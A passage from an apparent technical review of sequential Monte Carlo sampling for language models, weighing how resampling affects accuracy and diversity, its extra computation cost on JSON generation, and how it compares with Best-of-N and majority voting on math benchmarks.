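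Uneven weights matter for correctness only if the particles differ in ways that affect it. In the LiveCodeBench test, the normalisers varied enough to cause resampling, but the variation came from wording. In the planning task, an early choice of words can presumably commit the response to a wrong goal, and resampling raised the score from 8% to 40%.

Losing variety through resampling defeats the purpose when the aim is to draw representative samples, as with Power-SMC, but may do no harm when the user needs one good answer. Resampling doesn't always reduce variety, though. In the molecule task, Loula and colleagues found that it improved both the diversity of the molecules and their drug-likeness. Possibly the check had left most of the weight on a few valid molecules, and resampling gave the sampler more valid ones to build on.

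Many comparisons also give SMC more computation than its rivals. On JSON objects, Chan and colleagues measured the following times per response, in seconds:

| Model | One prompt | Token-level rule | SMC, 10 particles | SMC, 75 particles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.33 | 1.93 | 4.62 | 19.54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.27 | 2.19 | 4.86 | 26.24 |

Parallel processing kept the running time with ten particles to a little over twice that of the token-level rule, but this was still 14 to 18 times as long as using one prompt. Combining models with different vocabularies took far longer, 76 to 155 seconds with ten particles, because the sampler then works byte by byte.

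The evidence for SMC is stronger when it is compared with other methods that generate many responses. In tests by Loula and colleagues, SMC matched or exceeded the accuracy of weighted complete responses on three of four tasks, with a tenth as many particles. Their slower checks rarely added more than about 30 milliseconds per token. In the comparison with Best-of-32, both methods generated 32 responses, but SMC also had to run the large reward model on unfinished ones.

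In their mathematics tests, neither *Sampling for Quality* nor Golowich and colleagues compared SMC with majority voting, a strong, simple method that generates several solutions and returns the most common answer. In tests by Arzhantsev and colleagues, majority voting with 32 solutions raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on MATH500 from 80.6% to 92.0%, slightly higher than their own method scored.
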